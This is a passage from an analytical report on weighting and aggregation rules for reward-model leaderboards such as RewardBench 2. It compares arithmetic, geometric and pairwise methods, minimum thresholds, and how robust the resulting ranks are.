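| Safety | 16.7% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Focus | 16.7% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Ties | 16.7% | 20% | 0.27 | 0.82 |

Among top models, Safety scores barely predict leaderboard rank. This is partly because Safety scores vary little, but Focus scores vary nearly as much as Factuality scores and have as little influence as Safety. The rest of the explanation is that scores in different domains are correlated. The correlation is positive between Precise IF and Math (0.74) and between Safety and Focus (0.52), but negative between Math and Focus (−0.51). Converting the scores to z-scores gives every domain the same spread, but raises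 the main effect of Safety only to 0.15, compared with 0.50 for Factuality.

Much of this is due to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have the highest Math scores and the lowest Focus scores in the table. Without them, the correlation between Math and Focus is 0.08, and the main effect of Focus rises to 0.12. The main effect of Safety stays low, at 0.05.

A more general reason for caution is that the 21 models are on the list because their composite scores are high. A model with a weak domain makes such a list only if it is strong elsewhere, which lowers the correlations between domains even if there is no real trade-off between the skills. This affects the 18 trained models less. Each is the best of several training runs for one combination of base model and training data, but Malik and colleagues kept the weaker combinations, and the composite scores run from 62.0 to 76.1. On that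 list, Safety has a main effect of 0.20 and Ties has by far the largest, because Ties scores range from 49 to 88. A domain's influence therefore depends on the list of models as well as the test. The figures for the 21 top models are the relevant ones for someone choosing among the leaders.

Safety still counts toward the composite score, even though it has little influence on the ranking. Its weight is one sixth, so a model that lost 30 points on Safety would lose five points of its composite score. No model on the list has lost that much on Safety.

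Paruolo and colleagues derive a formula for the weights that give every measure the same influence. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the measures and $g$ lists their standard deviations, the weights that produce equal squared correlations are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}g$. For the 21 models, this gives Factuality a weight of about −10% and Precise IF about −9% (own calculation). A negative weight on Factuality would lower a model's score for getting more facts right, which would defeat the purpose of the leaderboard. A weighted mean with positive weights therefore can't give all six domains equal influence here. Paruolo and colleagues found the same for most of the indices they examined. They advise builders to stop presenting weights as importance and to publish the measured influence of each part.

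A domain can also lose its influence when nearly all the models do well on it. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 different chat models and tested them on the first RewardBench. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95% in the Chat category, so Chat could hardly separate the models, though it still made up a quarter of the composite score.

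### Weights hidden in item counts

The six domains count equally, so an item in a small domain counts for more than an item in a large one. The next table shows how much one item adds to the composite score on average, and what the domain weights would be if every prompt counted the same.

| Domain | Items | Composite points per item | Weight if all prompts count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 0.035 | 25.5% |
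| Precise IF | 160 | 0.104 | 8.6% |
| Math | 183 | 0.091 | 9.8% |
| Safety | 450 | 0.037 | 24.1% |
| Focus | 495 | 0.034 | 26.5% |
| Ties | 102 | 0.163 | 5.5% |

One Ties item moves the composite about 4.9 times as much as one Focus item. If every prompt counted equally, the top three would stay where they are, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall from 5th to 14th of 21 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 7th to 20th, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, would rise from 13th to 7th (own calculation). The Gemini models do best in Math and Precise IF, which have few items, and worst in Focus, which has the most.

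Weighting by domain is the better choice here. Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts and kept those that passed their checks. The item counts mostly reflect how much easier it is to find and check prompts for some skills than for others, so it would be odd to base the weight of mathematics on them.

Weighting by domain makes the composite less precise. Precise IF has only 160 items, so a score near the average of 47% has a standard error of about 3.9 points, and one sixth of that error carries into the composite. Some index builders therefore give more weight to measures with reliable data, but the OECD handbook warns that this favours whatever is easy to measure.

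### RewardBench 1 and the missing scores

The first RewardBench mixed the two approaches. Ai2 computed most section scores by giving every prompt in the section the same weight, and then averaged the sections:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{\text{Chat}+\text{Chat Hard}+\text{Safety}+\text{Reasoning}+0.5\times\text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}.$$

Reasoning had 1,431 of the 2,985 items in the four main sections, so a plain average over items would have given it nearly half the weight. Its items comprised 447 in mathematics and 984 in programming. Ai2 raised the weight of the mathematics items so that the two skills counted equally, which made each mathematics item worth 2.2 programming items.

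Ai2 gave mathematics and code equal weight but made no such correction in Safety. The right answer was a refusal in 490 of the 740 Safety items, and in the other 250 it was a helpful reply to a harmless request that sounded dangerous. A reward model that always rated the refusal higher would have scored 66%. If the two kinds of item had been weighted equally, it would have scored 50%, no better than guessing.

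Prior Sets were four older preference tests that Ai2 included for consistency with earlier research. Ai2 gave them half weight because they were noisy and lacked clearly defined tasks. Developers could also train on the tests' published training data, and the lower weight reduced how much this could raise their overall scores. Each test counted for a quarter of the section's score regardless of size. One had 221 items and another had 9,000, so each item in the smaller test counted about 41 times as much as one in the larger test.

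Some models had no Prior Sets score. For these, the leaderboard added the other four section scores and divided by 4 instead of 4.5. This is equivalent to giving the model a Prior Sets score equal to its average on the other four sections. Among the top 20 open models in Ai2's paper, the highest Prior Sets score was 75.3, while the best models averaged about 90 on the other sections. A strong model therefore got a higher overall score without a Prior Sets score than it would have with one.

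ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 lost a place this way. It averaged 90.8 on the four main sections, but its 74.3 on Prior Sets lowered its score to 89.0. Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM ranked above it, also with 89.0, but that score covered only the four main sections. In *Separate Scores*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, Haoxiang-Wang objected that the site was comparing scores with different weights and proposed an extra column without Prior Sets. To keep its lead under the full formula, the SteerLM model would have needed about 88.7 on Prior Sets, about 13 points more than any of those top 20 models scored (own calculation).

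The maintainer, Nathan Lambert, replied that the site already had a button to exclude Prior Sets from the ranking. He then turned the section off by default, so all models were compared on the same sections, and ArmoRM moved ahead. The change also cut the weight of Prior Sets from 11% to zero in the ranking most visitors saw. That helped models trained with DPO, which tended to do badly on those tests. The model stablelm-2-12b-chat, for example, scored 48.4 on Prior Sets, and excluding that section raises its average from 77.4 to 81.0.

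### Other ways to set weights

The choice of weighting method can change a ranking considerably. The OECD handbook applies several methods to the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight measures for 23 countries. Norway ranks 12th with equal weights, 16th with weights from experts' pairwise comparisons, and 5th when each country gets the weights that favour it most.

Experts can set the weights by budget allocation, in which they divide a fixed number of points among the measures. This works for up to about ten or twelve measures, so it can handle six domains. The handbook recommends experts who know the whole subject, since a specialist in one measure is likely to favour it. It also warns that people tend to give points to whatever they think needs urgent attention. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare the measures two at a time and rate how many times more important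 one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Six domains require 15 comparisons, and the redundancy lets you check whether the answers are consistent.

In *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe*, Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019) used comparisons of this kind for the European Innovation Scoreboard, which they criticise for lacking a proper weighting scheme. They consulted experts from universities, industry and government, and looked at each group's preferences separately. Their formula can also give a pair of measures more or less weight than the two have individually. A reward model leaderboard could similarly consult developers of coding assistants, companion chatbots and medical tools, who would probably disagree about the value of Safety. I would ask them directly how many points of Math they would give up for one point of Safety.

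**Principal component analysis** uses the correlations between the measures to find the weighted combination that captures as much of the variation in the data as possible. For the 21 reward models, the first such combination accounts for 37% of the variation after standardisation. Its weights are positive for Math and Precise IF and negative for Safety and Focus (own calculation), so a model would rise in the ranking by getting worse at recognising harmful answers. The procedure in the handbook avoids negative weights by squaring the coefficients, but the result still describes which scores move together. The weights also depend on how the components are extracted. In the Technology Achievement Index, the university measure gets a weight of 16% with one extraction method and 2% with another.

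**Benefit of the doubt.** Each model gets the weights that show it in the best light compared with the others:

$$\text{BOD}_c=\max_{w\ge 0}\;\frac{\sum_k w_k s_{ck}}{\max_m \sum_k w_k s_{mk}}.$$

A model scores 1 if any set of weights would put it in first place. Seven of the 21 models do (own calculation): Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, both LMUnit models, PGRM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, INF-ORM and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. The last of these ranks 15th on the leaderboard but scores 1 when all the weight is on Safety, where it leads by 0.2 points, or about one item. A seven-way tie for first does little to rank the models, and builders usually limit how much the weights can vary.

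The method is more useful for ruling models out. The other 14 would not come first under any weighting of the six domains. They include Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, in 6th place, which scores lower than the leading Skywork model in every domain. A user might still pick one of the 14 for its price or size, or because it suits a particular policy.

**Regression on outcomes.** If a leaderboard is meant to predict how useful a reward model will be, one could train policies with many reward models, measure the results, and fit the weights that best predict those results. This is the only method here that tests the weights against something outside the index.

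Ahrabian and colleagues did something similar one step earlier. They tried to predict how well a chat model would score on RewardBench after being turned into a reward model, using 33 common benchmarks and figures such as model size. Their regression method, elastic net, shrinks unhelpful weights to zero, which left only five inputs: two programming tests, a test of toxic language, a test of instruction following and the number of parameters. The predicted top five to ten models overlapped with the actual top models 18% more, on average, than those picked by the single benchmark with the highest correlation. But they fitted the final regression to all 40 models and seem to have measured the overlap on the same ones, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new models.

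Weights fitted to one outcome may not suit another. In best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found the strongest connection with Factuality. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, which used policies trained with DPO, mathematics was the best single predictor among that benchmark's domains. Weights fitted to these two outcomes would differ. Malik and colleagues also have just 17 PPO training runs, which is very little data for estimating six weights.

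### The case for equal weights

Equal weights are easy to understand, and no one can adjust them after seeing which model wins. They need no data, whereas errors in estimated weights may do more harm than the refinement does good. LMArena also found that the plain mean over its domains correlated well with the results of training. If the domain scores are strongly correlated, as the components of the HDI are, other weights would produce nearly the same ranking.

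That last argument is weak for the top of RewardBench 2. The average correlation between two domains is 0.74 in the 2009 HDI but 0.08 among the 21 leading reward models (own calculation). When domains are this weakly correlated, much of the ranking depends on the weights.

The effect of equal weights also depends on how the builder divides the subject into domains. RewardBench 1 put mathematics and programming together in one section. If RewardBench 2 similarly combined Math and Precise IF and weighted the resulting five domains equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall from 5th to 8th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 7th to 13th (own calculation). Neither division is obviously the right one. RewardBench 2 also has no programming domain, which effectively gives zero weight to a skill that many developers care about.

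Weighting each domain one sixth is a sensible default for a leaderboard with many kinds of users, since nobody currently has a justification for other weights. Ai2 could publish each domain's influence next to its weight and recalculate it as models are added. Visitors would then see that Safety and Focus barely separate the top models, and that they need to check those columns themselves.

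## Aggregation rules and how far strength may offset weakness

Compensability is the degree to which a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. In an arithmetic mean with equal weights, one extra point in Math offsets one lost point in Safety, whether the model's Safety score is 95 or 35. Other ways to combine the same six scores change this tradeoff as a domain gets weaker, or allow no offset at all.

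da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, review the options for national statistics and sort them into three classes. Under a fully compensatory rule, a gain elsewhere makes up for any deficit at a constant rate. Under a partially compensatory rule, the price rises as the weak score falls. Under a non-compensatory rule, no gain elsewhere can lift the result above what the weakest score allows.

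### One formula from the average to the minimum

The generalised mean covers all three classes with a single setting, $p$. For six equally weighted domain scores $s_1,\dots,s_6$, it is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}s_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$, the power mean of the six domain scores is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the sixth root of the product of the scores. At $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lowering $p$ gives the weakest domain more influence on the result.

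The OECD handbook compares two imaginary countries, one with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with four 6s. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of only 2.14. Raising one of its 1s to 2 would increase its geometric mean by 19%, while raising one of the other country's 6s to 7 would increase that country's by 4%. A geometric mean therefore gives a country more reason to improve its low scores than an arithmetic mean does.

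To find the exchange rate, suppose a model loses a small amount $\delta_j$ in domain $j$ and gains $\delta_k$ in domain $k$. The arithmetic mean changes by $(\delta_k-\delta_j)/6$, so it stays the same if $\delta_k=\delta_j$. For the geometric mean $G$, it's easier to work with logarithms:

$$\ln G=\frac{1}{6}\sum_k \ln s_k .$$

A small change $\delta_k$ moves $\ln s_k$ by about $\delta_k/s_k$. The gain and the loss cancel when $\delta_k/s_k=\delta_j/s_j$, which gives

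$$\delta_k=\frac{s_k}{s_j}\,\delta_j .$$

For any $p$, the rate is $(s_k/s_j)^{1-p}$. This matters for a model with uneven scores, such as QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which ranks 8th on RewardBench 2 and scores 37.2 on Precise IF and 95.4 on Focus.

| Rule | $p$ | Focus points needed per point lost in Precise IF |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | near 0 | 2.6 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 6.6 |
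| Minimum | towards −∞ | No gain is enough |

These rates hold for small changes, and QRM can gain only 4.6 more points in Focus. Even a perfect Focus score would make up for a loss of just 1.7 points in Precise IF under the geometric mean and 0.7 under the harmonic mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 61.9 in Precise IF and 80.5 in Focus, so its geometric rate is only 1.3.

The geometric mean ranks models by the product of their domain scores. If successes are independent, this product can be read as the chance of getting one random item from each domain right. If we treat the Ties score as a percentage like the others, that chance is 34% for the first-place model, 24.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23.6% for LMUnit-llama3.1-70b.

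### How the RewardBench 2 ranking changes

The next table ranks models by each of the four means, using the 21 rows published by Malik and colleagues. The first column gives the leaderboard's own ranks, and the other figures were calculated for this report. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
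| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4= |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Databricks PGRM | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 8 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15= |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 15= |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 | 9 | 8 | 4= |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rises to 3rd under the geometric mean because it has no very low score, but its 78.9 is only slightly ahead of LMUnit-llama3.1-70b (78.6) and PGRM (78.3). QRM falls five places. When models are ranked by their lowest score, Gemini is 2nd and LMUnit-llama3.1-70b drops from 3rd to 8th.

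Ranking models by their lowest raw domain score gives the same order as ranking them by Precise IF, because that domain is the lowest for all 21 models. The 1,705 prompts in the other domains, out of 1,865 in the benchmark, therefore have no effect on the order. Nine prompts separate the models in joint 4th place from the one in 8th.

The geometric mean also favors Precise IF. At these models' average scores, one point of Precise IF moves the mean about twice as much as one point of Focus or Safety, giving Precise IF an effective weight of 26% and Safety 13%. Switching to the geometric mean to make Safety count for more would make it count for less, because most models already score above 90 on Safety.

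These results also depend on where the scale starts. Subtracting 25 points from every score leaves the order by arithmetic mean unchanged, but it reduces low scores by a larger proportion, which can change the order by geometric mean. With the correction for guessing applied to the five domains that have four answers per item, QRM drops from 13th to 16th by geometric mean. Min-max scaling sets the lowest score in each domain to zero, and a single zero makes a model's geometric mean zero. Five models then tie for last place, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 3rd on raw scores.

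A builder who wants a geometric mean therefore has to choose the zero point deliberately. In *MLS-Bench*, a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, Lyu and colleagues combine metrics within each test setting by a weighted arithmetic mean, and then combine the settings by a geometric mean to stop a method from making up for failure in one setting by exploiting another. Their zero is the worst human-designed baseline, so a method that only matches that baseline on every metric in one setting gets zero for the whole task. This makes sense for a benchmark that tests whether a method works across settings, but RewardBench 2 has no such reference point.

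### Rules that use only the order

The Borda count uses only the order of the models in each domain, whereas the means above also use the size of the differences between them. With $N$ models, the best in a domain gets $N-1$ points, the next $N-2$, and so on down to zero for the last. Ranking models by total points gives the same order as ranking them by average rank. The method is still compensatory, because a few very high places can make up for several low ones.

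Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and asks which is better in more domains. The OECD handbook describes a version by Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo that works in two steps. First, for every pair of models $j$ and $k$, add up the weights of the domains in which $j$ does better, plus half the weight of any ties:

$$e_{jk}=\sum_{\text{$j$ better}}w_q+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{tied}}w_q .$$

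The second step is the Kemeny rule. For each possible ranking of the models, it adds up $e_{jk}$ over all pairs in which the ranking places $j$ above $k$, then selects the ranking with the highest total. Five models have 120 possible rankings, but 21 models have about $5\times10^{19}$, so larger lists need a search algorithm.

Under pairwise rules, a weight expresses importance, because a domain with twice the weight counts twice as much in each comparison, however widely its scores are spread. Paruolo and colleagues recommend considering such rules for this reason. Pairwise rules also need no normalisation, since rescaling a domain doesn't change which model is ahead. The choice of aggregation rule can change rankings a lot. In the handbook's Technology Achievement Index, South Korea ranks 5th by arithmetic mean, 9th by the pairwise method and 16th by geometric mean.

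On RewardBench 2, the first-place Skywork model beats each of the other 20 models in most of the domains where their scores differ, so it stays first. The Copeland score, a simpler method, subtracts each model's losses from its wins. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b comes second by this score, and LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, PGRM and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B tie for third. Gemini 2.5 Pro shares 11th place (own calculation).

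The trouble with majorities is that they can go round in a circle. Three models on the published list do so, each winning by four domains to two:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Factuality, Precise IF, Math and Ties.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, a reward model from Ai2, on Precise IF, Math, Safety and Focus.
- The Ai2 model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on Factuality, Safety, Focus and Ties.

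The Kemeny rule can often resolve such cycles. In an example from Condorcet with 60 criteria, *a* beats *b* by 33 to 27, *b* beats *c* by 42 to 18, and *c* beats *a* by 35 to 25. The order *b*, *c*, *a* has the most support because it overrides only the narrowest majority. But each of the three reward models beats one other by the same margin, so three orders tie for the most support. To rank the models, a leaderboard would need unequal weights, more domains or a separate tie-break.

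The Borda count always gives every model a score, but like any average of ranks it can make the order of two models depend on a third. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b and PGRM each win three domains against the other, so they tie when only those two are ranked. Adding Gemini 2.5 Flash puts PGRM ahead by 7 points to 6, while adding Claude Opus 4 instead puts LMUnit ahead by 8 to 7. The handbook gives a more extreme example, in which removing the last-placed of four countries reverses the order of the other three. The Kemeny rule can also produce reversals, though less often.

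Both kinds of rule ignore the size of a difference, so even a nominally non-compensatory rule can penalize severe weakness only lightly. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by four domains to two, though two of its wins are by only 0.7 points on Ties and 1.2 on Factuality, and its losses are by 24.4 points on Precise IF and 22.6 on Math. da Silva Vieira and colleagues found the same problem when they compared 17 methods on ten fictitious countries. A country with the worst result on both environmental indicators came sixth under two pairwise rules because it did well on the other three indicators, while most rules that use the actual scores put it ninth or tenth.

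A rule that follows the majority can also give the other rankings little influence. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) combines rankings of cities by GDP per capita, air quality and sunniness. The top five under the Kemeny rule are the same five cities as the top five by GDP, including Dublin and Zurich, which are among the five least sunny. The paper's alternative squares each input ranking's distance from the result, which penalizes a large disagreement with any one of them more heavily. Neither Dublin nor Zurich makes the top five under that rule.

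Even complete pairwise results don't show whether the same users are outvoted each time. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two imaginary groups of users ranking six language models. The vote split between any two models is the same in both groups, so a ranking based on those splits is also the same. In the first group, 40% of users have the opposite preferences to the rest and rank the top three models last. In the second, every user's favourite is among those three. Similarly, a pairwise table that compares models across domains instead of users doesn't show whether a model's defeats all come from the same skill.

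One strong argument for combining ranks instead of scores is that ranks can stay the same when a flaw in a test shifts every model's score. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which adding random labels to a benchmark changed accuracy but preserved the ranking. Its method turns each test item into a small ranking of models, then fits a statistical model to all of these rankings, so it can combine different metrics and handle missing results. The resulting rankings agreed with those from the usual averages to varying degrees on four leaderboards, with rank correlations from 0.64 to 0.99. RewardBench 2 would gain less in return for the information that ranks lose, because most of its scores already share a unit and all the listed models have a score in every domain.

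### Minimum thresholds

A threshold, or floor, sets the lowest acceptable score in a domain. For example, a developer might accept only reward models that score at least 90 on Safety and then rank those by their average. On the published list, this rule would reject Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and the two Ai2 models, however well they scored in other domains. The rule is therefore non-compensatory below the floor and fully compensatory above it.

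The floor has to affect the final ranking. If a builder only sets failing Safety scores to zero and then takes an arithmetic mean, the other five domains can still make up for the failure. For a public index, da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend that a failing unit stay on the list and receive the lowest composite score. If failing units were removed, they would no longer be compared with the others, and some participants might fail on purpose to avoid a bad rank.

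Floors are easy to explain, but they can pass one model and fail another when their scores barely differ. With a Safety floor of 90, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would pass at 90.3 and Claude Opus 4 would fail at 89.5, a difference of about four prompts. With a floor of 50% on Precise IF, LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, which is third on the leaderboard, would fail by two prompts. A developer can reduce this problem by using more items to retest models that score close to the floor.

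A related method, ELECTRE, applies the floor to the difference between two models' scores. One model outranks another if it is at least as good on enough of the weighted criteria and not too far behind on any of them. The leaderboard's builder has to choose and justify the gap that triggers this second condition, called a veto. With a veto at 20 points, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 could no longer outrank Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it trails by more than 20 points in both Precise IF and Math.

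### A trade-off that the average does not show

Two of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained show how much an average can hide a change in what a model does well. Both started from Tulu 8B SFT, an open language model. One was trained on the Tulu preference mix, about 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the other on the Skywork mix, 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets. A third model was trained on both mixes.

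| Training data | Factuality | Precise IF | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 74.3 | 35.6 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 56.1 | 63.5 |
| Skywork | 62.9 | 37.5 | 60.7 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 57.5 | 66.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |

The Skywork mix has the higher average score, by 3.2 points. The reward model trained on it is much better at recognising answers that stay on the question (22.4 points higher on Focus) but much worse at recognising false ones (11.4 points lower on Factuality). With each of the other four base models on which the team tried both mixes, the Skywork mix also has the higher average but scores between 8.5 and 12.9 points lower on Factuality.

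This is a poor trade-off for many uses, because Factuality is more closely related than Focus to success in best-of-N sampling. But the Tulu mix would score higher overall only if Factuality had a weight of more than 35%, with the other categories sharing the rest equally.

Limiting compensation doesn't help here either. The Skywork mix also scores higher on the geometric mean (63.9 to 61.4) and the minimum (37.5 to 35.6), and it wins by four domains to two. Factuality fell a long way but stayed well above Precise IF. The geometric mean and the minimum penalise low scores, and the majority rule counts wins, so none of them penalises a large loss as such. A Factuality floor of 70 would exclude the Skywork-only model and keep the other two.

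The VERA judge that became much worse at Safety while its average rose slightly is a similar case. Its geometric mean would also have risen, by about 0.6%, if its other five scores had all risen by the same proportion (own calculation).

Combining the two datasets recovers nearly all the lost Factuality and keeps most of the gain in Focus. Developers who looked only at the first two averages might have dropped the Tulu data and missed this result.

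### The arguments for and against limiting compensation

The main argument for limiting how far strong domains can offset weak ones is that training can amplify a reward model's errors. In PPO, the policy moves toward whatever scores well. If the reward model can't tell true statements from false ones, it will favour something else, perhaps a confident tone or a longer answer, and the policy will learn to produce that. Scoring Focus prompts accurately doesn't correct this error. More training lets the policy move further toward these mistakes, so a weak domain may do more damage than its share of the average suggests. This mechanism is likely, but leaderboard scores can't confirm it. Preference Proxy Evaluations provides some supporting evidence, as low quantiles of the scores predicted training results better than averages did.

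da Silva Vieira and colleagues make a related argument about indices that governments use as targets. Under full compensation, the cheapest way to raise the index is to improve whatever is easiest, even if something essential gets worse. In the case of a leaderboard, this applies most directly to the people who build reward models. A policy never sees the composite score, but a developer who wants a higher rank does, and can add training data for the domain where points come most cheaply.

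Some requests also need several skills at once. A useful reply to a medical question has to be true, safe and on topic, and being on topic doesn't make up for being false. The review compares this to a crop whose growth is limited by its scarcest nutrient. If most requests were like this, a geometric mean or even a minimum would describe usefulness better than an arithmetic mean.

The right aggregation rule depends largely on whether harm grows faster than the shortfall in the score. If every missed point did the same harm, and the harm stayed within its own domain, a weighted arithmetic mean would be the right summary, and an extra penalty for low scores would distort it. Nobody has measured how harm grows as scores fall in the six RewardBench 2 domains.

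One argument against ranking models by their lowest domain score is that the lowest score often comes from the hardest test. Taking the minimum treats percentages from different tests as if they measured the same level of skill. The models average 47% on Precise IF and 93% on Focus, but this doesn't show that they are worse at checking constraints in any sense that matters for training. If Ai2 had written easier constraints, Math might have been the lowest domain.

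Precise IF is also noisy because it has so few items. For LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, the average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and using the minimum instead makes the score almost four times less precise (own calculation). The geometric mean also reduces precision, but by less.

A weak domain may also be irrelevant to the job. Developers can often check constraints with code during training, as the benchmark does. In that case, the reward model's Precise IF score matters little, and a rule that ranked models by it would be misleading.

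Paruolo and colleagues go further and suggest leaving measures uncombined when there are important trade-offs between them. The negative correlation between Math and Focus on the published list looks like such a case, although two Gemini models account for most of it. A public leaderboard will probably keep its single number, and the arithmetic mean is still the better choice for that, since it is the least noisy of these rules and readers can work out what it does. Developers who can't accept a particular weakness should set a minimum score for that domain before they look at the ranks.

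### Four checks on an aggregation rule

da Silva Vieira and colleagues propose four checks that any builder of an index can run. The first is to state the compensability class of the rule and say where in the construction the index deals with things like limits and thresholds. RewardBench 2 uses a fully compensatory rule and has no thresholds.

The second check compares the chosen ranking with those from the generalised mean at several values of $p$, using the same weights. The builder reports which $p$ matches best, how strongly the rankings correlate, and how many units move and how far. For the 21 reward models, the leaderboard's order has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the geometric mean, 0.89 with the harmonic mean and 0.57 with the minimum. Fifteen models change places under the geometric mean, but only two move more than two places (own calculations). In the review's example with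 fictitious countries, the correlation between the arithmetic mean and the minimum was much higher, at 0.88.

The third check needs no real data, because the builder invents a balanced profile and a lopsided one with the same arithmetic mean, then calculates the lopsided profile's score as a percentage of the balanced one's under each rule. For example, one reward model might score 75 in all six domains, and another 100 in three domains and 50 in the other three. The lopsided model's score is 100% of the balanced model's under the arithmetic mean, 94% under the geometric mean, 89% under the harmonic mean and 67% under the minimum. The builder has to state the scoring scale, because moving its zero point changes these percentages.

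This check is useful because a rule's class is a poor guide to how strict it is. The geometric mean is only partially compensatory, yet a zero in one domain makes the whole score zero. Other rules in the same class barely penalise imbalance. The review classifies the median as non-compensatory, but the median doesn't penalise imbalance at all. For example, scores of 90, 70, 60, 50 and 30 have the same median as 90, 90, 60, 30 and 30.

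The fourth check is to report the range of ranks each model takes across defensible methods, weights, scales and thresholds. If the ranges are narrow and the correlations high, the review's advice is to use the simplest transparent rule and publish the check beside it. If the ranges are wide, the builder should report ranges or groups, explain why they chose the rule, and keep the separate scores visible. RewardBench 2 falls in between. The first-place model stays first under every rule applied to the raw scores here, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranges from 2nd to joint 11th.

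In *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach*, Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero (2021) propose a compact way to show how much a country's score depends on letting strengths offset weaknesses. They give each country an interval. The upper end allows full offsetting, the lower end allows none, and the width indicates how unbalanced the country is. They suggest ranking countries by the upper end and using the width as a warning.

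A simple version for reward models would show the lowest domain score next to the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval would run from 61.9 to 79.5, and QRM-Gemma-2-27B's from 37.2 to 76.7. The averages differ by less than three points, but QRM's interval is more than twice as wide. The leaderboard could add this without changing any model's rank. It should also name the lowest domain, so developers can tell whether the weakness matters for their planned use.

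## Testing whether a ranking survives other defensible choices

Changing one step of the calculation at a time puts Gemini 2.5 Pro anywhere from 2nd to 14th on RewardBench 2. But an index combines all these choices, and their effects can add up or cancel out. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005) proposed two techniques for this problem in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*. Uncertainty analysis varies all the choices at once and measures how far each rank moves. Sensitivity analysis then measures how much each choice contributes to that movement.

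### From a list of options to a range of ranks

The OECD handbook applies both techniques to the Technology Achievement Index. The procedure has five steps.

1. List the options for each choice. The handbook allows three normalisations (min-max, z-scores or none), three aggregation rules (arithmetic mean, geometric mean or pairwise majority) and three weighting methods. It also allows one measure to drop out, and takes the weights from any one of 20 experts.
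2. Give every option a probability. "Drop nothing" gets one chance in nine, and so does dropping each of the eight measures.
3. Draw a combination at random. Some combinations make no sense. Z-scores can be negative, for example, so they can't go into a geometric mean.
4. Calculate the index and rank all the countries. If a measure has dropped out, scale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.
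5. Repeat many times, then report each country's median rank and the range between its 5th and 95th percentiles.

The handbook also reports that countries moved an average of almost three places from their published ranks on this index. Countries in the middle of the table moved more than those at the top and bottom. The handbook concludes that if experts really disagree this much about how to build the index, the index is not a robust measure of technology achievement.

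The list of alternative choices to test should contain only those that a competent leaderboard builder might have made and defended. Any ranking will look fragile if the list is long and full of eccentric options, or solid if it is short and the options are nearly identical.

### Rank ranges for the top ten reward models

The next table shows ranks from eight ways of scoring the 21 models that Malik and colleagues list: the plain mean, min-max scaling, z-scores, mean rank, equal weight for every prompt, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the lowest domain score. The last column uses the plain mean again but leaves out one domain at a time (own calculations).

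| Model | Published rank | Range over eight rules | Range with one domain left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 2 | 2–4 | 2–3 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 3 | 3–8 | 3–5 |
| Databricks PGRM | 4 | 4–6 | 4–6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 2–14 | 2–9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 6 | 4–7 | 3–7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 3–20 | 6–13 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 8 | 6–20 | 5–11 |
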